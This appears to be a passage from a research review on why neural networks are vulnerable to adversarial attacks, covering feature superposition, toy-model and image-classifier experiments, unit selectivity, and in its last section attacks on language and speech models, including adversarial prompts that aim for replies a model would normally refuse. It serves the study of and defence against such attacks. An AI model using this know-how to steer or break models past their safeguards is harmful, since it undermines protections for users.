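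In an experiment on these units, researchers could delete from a trained network only the units that are idle on ordinary images of every class, leaving the other weights unchanged. They would then run AutoAttack and an adaptive attack on the remaining network. As a control, they would delete the same number of units that are active but have equally small ablation effects. If robustness rose only in the network without the idle units, neither retraining nor the network's smaller size could explain the increase.

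## Does an attack act on particular units or on features spread across them?

Pruning and ablation studies rank single units by importance, but a network can represent a property of an image, such as "has wheels", as a pattern of activation across many units. Researchers call the property a feature and the pattern a direction. If an attack works by changing features, ranking single units may not help much in finding where the network is vulnerable.

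A layer of 512 units can have at most 512 directions at right angles to one another. If it represents more features than that, some of their directions must overlap, which is called superposition. Overlap does little harm on ordinary images because few features are present at once, but an attacker can create combinations that ordinary images never contain.

### Three features in two units

Suppose two units represent three features. Fur activates only unit 1, wheels activate only unit 2, and wings activate both, with 0.6 on unit 1 and 0.8 on unit 2. To detect wings, the next layer adds 0.6 times unit 1 to 0.8 times unit 2, subtracts a threshold of 0.2 and replaces negative results with zero.

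| Present in the image | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Wings reading before the threshold | Final wings reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wings at 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Fur at 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.12 | 0 |
| Wheels at 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Fur and wheels at 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.28 | 0.08 |

A trace of fur or a trace of wheels alone produces a false wing reading below the threshold, but both together produce one above it. An attacker can therefore make the network detect wings without adding anything that looks like a wing. The effect can be much larger in a wide layer. If 100 features each overlap the target's direction by 0.1, raising each by 0.05 adds 0.5 to the target's reading.

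The vulnerability comes from the angles between the directions, which don't depend on how the directions line up with the units. We could rotate all three directions together until wings activate only unit 1. If we rotate the next layer's weights the same way, every reading stays the same, and every attack has the same effect. Before the rotation, ablating unit 2 cut the reading for real wings from 1.00 to 0.36, ignoring the threshold. After the rotation, ablating unit 2 leaves the reading at 1.00, so the unit no longer matters for wings even though the network is just as vulnerable.

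This argument requires a layer that passes its values on linearly. A ReLU on each unit would zero the negative activations that the rotation creates, so the argument applies only loosely to the channels in most of the earlier experiments.

The example also suggests why deleting units might make a network less robust. Without unit 1, wheels and wings both activate only unit 2, so the network can't tell them apart. Removing a unit that seems unimportant could make the remaining features overlap more. This may contribute to the loss of robustness that Merkle and colleagues saw in heavily pruned networks whose clean accuracy had held up, though nobody has measured overlap in those networks.

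### Superposition in toy networks

Elhage and colleagues tested the link between superposition and vulnerability to attacks in 2022, using small networks with known features. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a 2026 survey by Shi, Li and colleagues, vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed.

Gorton and Lewis extended this work in 2025 with a more standard attack. They trained 30 toy networks to compress 100 input features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct all 100. Across the networks, they varied the chance that a given feature was present from 100% down to 10%. The rarer the features are, the more of them a network represents in its hidden units. They then attacked each network with a single gradient step, limited to a tenth of the average input's length.

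Vulnerability rose with the number of features per hidden unit, with a correlation of about 0.99 for the attack from 2022. It dipped once, in networks that arranged their features in opposite pairs. Making features rarer also changes the inputs, which could affect vulnerability by itself. Gorton and Lewis argue that this change should make networks with more superposition look safer, because fewer active features leave fewer ReLUs open to the attack.

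Their second experiment keeps the inputs the same and changes the training. Networks trained on a mixture of ordinary and adversarial inputs represented fewer features per hidden unit. In the pair they compared in detail, the ordinarily trained network had about twice as much overlap between features. Adversarially trained networks were often more robust than their amount of superposition would predict, so the arrangement of the features seems to matter as well as their number.

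The third experiment used ResNet-18s trained on ImageNet against attacks of different strengths. Nobody knows the true features of such a network, so Gorton and Lewis measured how well sparse autoencoders could reconstruct its activations from 8, 16 or 32 active features. The reconstructions were better for the more robust networks. The researchers take this as a sign of less superposition and could think of no other explanation.

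*Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) cites earlier findings that adversarial training makes a network's activations vary along fewer directions. Such activations would be easier to reconstruct from a few features even if none of the features overlapped. The description of the experiment also appears to contain an error, since the widths it gives for the four stages of the ResNet-18, 256 to 2,048 channels, are those of a ResNet-50.

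### Which features do robust networks drop?

If adversarial training leaves a network with fewer features, the ones it drops could be the least important. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) tested a similar idea in the same kind of toy network. Of the 100 features, 30 were strong (values up to 6.0) and 70 were weak (values up to 0.2). At all four sparsity levels tested, the adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 weak features. At two of those levels, the ordinarily trained network kept all 100.

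The weak features are also the least important ones on ordinary inputs. Reconstruction error depends on the square of a feature's value, so losing a weak feature adds only about a nine-hundredth as much error as losing a strong one. This is the clearest case of low-importance elements being the vulnerable ones, but the experiment's design almost guarantees it. The attack's limit was roughly five to seven times the largest value a weak feature could take, so an attacker could easily erase or fake one. Because a feature's size determined both its importance and its fragility, the experiment can't separate the two. Elimadi also restricted the main tests to sparsity levels at which adversarial training consistently dropped more features.

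Results from trained classifiers are less consistent. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) uses sparse autoencoders to estimate how many features a layer effectively uses. The count depends on how evenly the total activation is divided among the features. Four features with equal shares count as four, but if one has 97% of the activation and the other three have 1% each, the count is about 1.2. In toy networks, this estimate correlated at 0.94 with a reference value calculated from the weights.

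They then trained networks adversarially on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (a similar set of clothing images) and CIFAR-10. Adversarial training raised the feature count when there were only two classes, in some cases doubling it, but lowered it by up to 60% when there were ten. Wide networks tended to gain features and narrow ones to lose them. In a full-width ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the count fell in the early layers and rose sharply in the deeper ones.

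So a network can become more robust while using more features, which contradicts the simplest version of the superposition account. Gorton and Lewis's result might still fit this pattern, since telling 1,000 ImageNet classes apart is a hard task for a ResNet-18. The feature count also measures how evenly activity is spread, not how much the features' directions overlap, so a robust network could use more features and still arrange them to interfere less.

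### Does the arrangement of features predict attacks?

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) studied the overlap directly in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*. An earlier version appeared in October 2025 as *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition*. They treated each class as a feature because the weights into a class's logit show exactly which direction the network uses for it.

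The researchers began with an artificial task. Each class has its own group of inputs, and the correct answer is the class whose inputs have the largest sum. The network compresses all the inputs into a few dimensions, called the bottleneck, and calculates the logits from them. Because the sums determine the correct answer, the researchers could check whether an altered input still belonged to its original class.

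In this network, the change that does most to raise class b above class a is

δ ∝ Wᵀ(w_b − w_a)

where W is the matrix that maps the inputs into the bottleneck, and w_a and w_b are the two classes' directions. This limits the total straight-line size of the change, but otherwise it matches the earlier formula for what steers an attack. An input belonging to a third class changes in proportion to how far its direction overlaps with w_b − w_a.

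An example with three classes in two dimensions shows how much the arrangement of class directions matters. Suppose the directions for classes 1 and 2 are at right angles. If the direction for class 3 lies halfway between them, an attack from class 1 to class 2 does not change class 3's inputs. If we rotate class 3's direction by 90 degrees, away from class 2, the same attack changes class 3's inputs about 1.4 times as much as those of classes 1 and 2. The formula does not depend on how useful class 3 is on ordinary inputs.

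PGD found changes close to these predictions, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 means the same direction. This match alone is weak evidence for superposition, because the formula holds for any linear network. Comparing bottlenecks is more informative. The table shows their accuracy under attack for different numbers of classes per dimension.

| Bottleneck | One class per dimension | Two per dimension | Three per dimension | Four per dimension |
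|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| Five dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

The number of classes can't explain the whole pattern, although adding classes also gives the attacker more wrong answers to target. Accuracy was 11.1% with eight classes in two dimensions, but 87.2% with ten classes in five dimensions. When the bottleneck had one dimension for every class, 1,000 attempts produced no genuine adversarial examples, because any change that altered the network's answer also altered the correct one.

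The researchers also varied which inputs tended to occur together in the training data. When these correlations forced separately trained networks to arrange their features in similar ways, 98% of the attacks made for one network worked on another. With uncorrelated inputs, only 5% did.

#### From the artificial task to images

Stevinson and colleagues then put bottlenecks before the last layer of vision transformers. They used only the class directions to predict how each attack would affect classes other than the original and the target. The table compares these predictions with the measured effects of PGD attacks at 2/255 on CIFAR-10. "Corrupted" images have ordinary damage such as blur or noise.

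| Bottleneck dimensions | Correlation with prediction | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on corrupted images | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 50.2% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 66.5% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 74.8% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 77.2% | 13.8% |

The class directions predicted the attacks well when the bottleneck was tight. This is partly because, mathematically, any movement in a two-dimensional bottleneck changes all ten logits together in a fixed pattern. The result was similar without a bottleneck when strong weight decay reduced the activations to a few main directions, so the effect doesn't depend on the bottleneck layer.

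The last column is a problem for the broader claim that vulnerability requires superposition. With ten dimensions for ten classes, the directions in the last layer no longer have to overlap, yet accuracy under attack was only 2.3 points higher than with two dimensions. As a share of clean accuracy, it was lower, at 15% compared with 20%. Features in earlier layers may still overlap, or the attacks may exploit something else. Stevinson and colleagues use this flat column to argue that the vulnerability isn't a general result of reduced capacity. They conclude only that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable.

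### Making units more or less selective

Leavitt and Morcos changed how strongly individual units favoured one class by adding a term to the training loss that rewarded or penalised the units' average selectivity. They measured selectivity with the index that Morcos and colleagues had used in their ablation study. They trained ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, and ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10. For each setting, they trained 5 or 20 copies from different random starting weights.

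Lower selectivity helped with ordinary damage to the images. In ResNet-18, average accuracy on corrupted images rose from 13.5% to 17%, with gains for all 15 kinds of corruption. An earlier workshop paper, *On the relationship between class selectivity, dimensionality, and robustness* (2020), also divided these scores by accuracy on undamaged images, and lower selectivity still helped with 12 of the 15 kinds.

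Adversarial attacks had the opposite effect. As the attacks grew stronger, the less selective networks lost more accuracy under both the fast gradient sign method and PGD. Adversarial training also made units more selective, and stronger adversarial training increased selectivity further.

To explain the difference, the researchers measured how strongly each unit responded to small changes in the pixels. In less selective networks, this response varied less between images, and usually less between units. They interpret this to mean that the units of such a network take part more consistently, which gives an attacker a "larger attack surface". Spreading information across units dilutes the effect of random damage because it pushes them in unrelated directions, whereas an attacker can coordinate the pushes.

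They also counted the directions needed to describe the changes in activation. In the early layers, adversarial changes needed more directions than changes from ordinary corruption, and changes in less selective networks needed more than changes in selective ones. This fits an attack spread over many units.

However, the outputs of less selective networks were also generally more sensitive to small pixel changes, which could by itself explain their vulnerability, whether or not the units took part consistently. The attacks may also have been weak. PGD moved each pixel by only 0.0001 per step, so it would need more than 600 steps to reach its limit of 16/255. Leavitt and Morcos checked for gradient masking and concluded that it didn't fully explain the result, but they didn't use AutoAttack.

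If the interpretation is right, a network that spreads its computation across many units may be little affected by the loss of any one, and may also be easier to attack. But that would be a difference between networks, and the least important units within a network needn't be the ones the attack uses most. Leavitt and Morcos didn't compare each unit's ablation effect with its response to an attack, and the earlier ablation studies found that selectivity is a poor guide to importance.

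### Transformers and language models

Superposition should be common in language models. Llama 3 8B, for example, uses a vector of 4,096 values to choose among more than 128,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), so the directions for different tokens have to overlap. Single units also seem to matter less in larger models. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment in which ablating one unit that detects French text raised the loss by 8% in a model with 70 million parameters, but by only 0.2% in one with 6.9 billion.

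An attacker can change a pixel by a fraction of a brightness level, but has to replace, add or remove whole tokens in text because the model looks up each one in a fixed table of vectors. Even a single replacement can change the activations a lot, and no natural counterpart to ε limits the change. A large shift in a unit may then only reflect the new words. Many attacks on language models also aim for a harmful reply that the model would normally refuse to give, so there may be no true class and no margin to measure.

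Earlier experiments on language models therefore give only indirect evidence. Qin and colleagues added random noise to the numerical form of the text, which no one could do by typing a prompt, and Labiosa and colleagues used typos that weren't designed to mislead the model.

Models that accept speech are closer to image classifiers, because an attacker can alter a recording slightly. *SPIRIT* (2025) proposes a defence for such models, hypothesising that attacks exploit particular units that are highly sensitive to noise. The method ranks units by the average absolute change in their activations under adversarial audio, then modifies the highest-ranked ones. This treats individual units as the right thing to rank, but the ranking doesn't measure how important those units are for processing ordinary speech.

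Some evidence comes from an image-processing transformer in a CLIP model, which learns from images paired with text. Stevinson and colleagues replaced one layer's activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of them, using images that the attack had caused the model to misclassify every time. After the replacement, the model still misclassified 98% to 99% of them at three of the four layers tested, and 89% at the last. The autoencoder's learned features therefore preserved most of the attack's effect. The experiment didn't identify which features were responsible or measure how much they mattered on ordinary images.

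A brief search found no study that compares how important a language model's units are on ordinary text with how they respond to adversarial prompts. Researchers could measure importance by ablating units on ordinary text, then measure how far the same units' activations shift when an attacker changes a few tokens. The control would replace the same number of tokens with harmless alternatives instead of adding random noise. Repeating the comparison with features from a sparse autoencoder would help show whether it is better to rank units or features.
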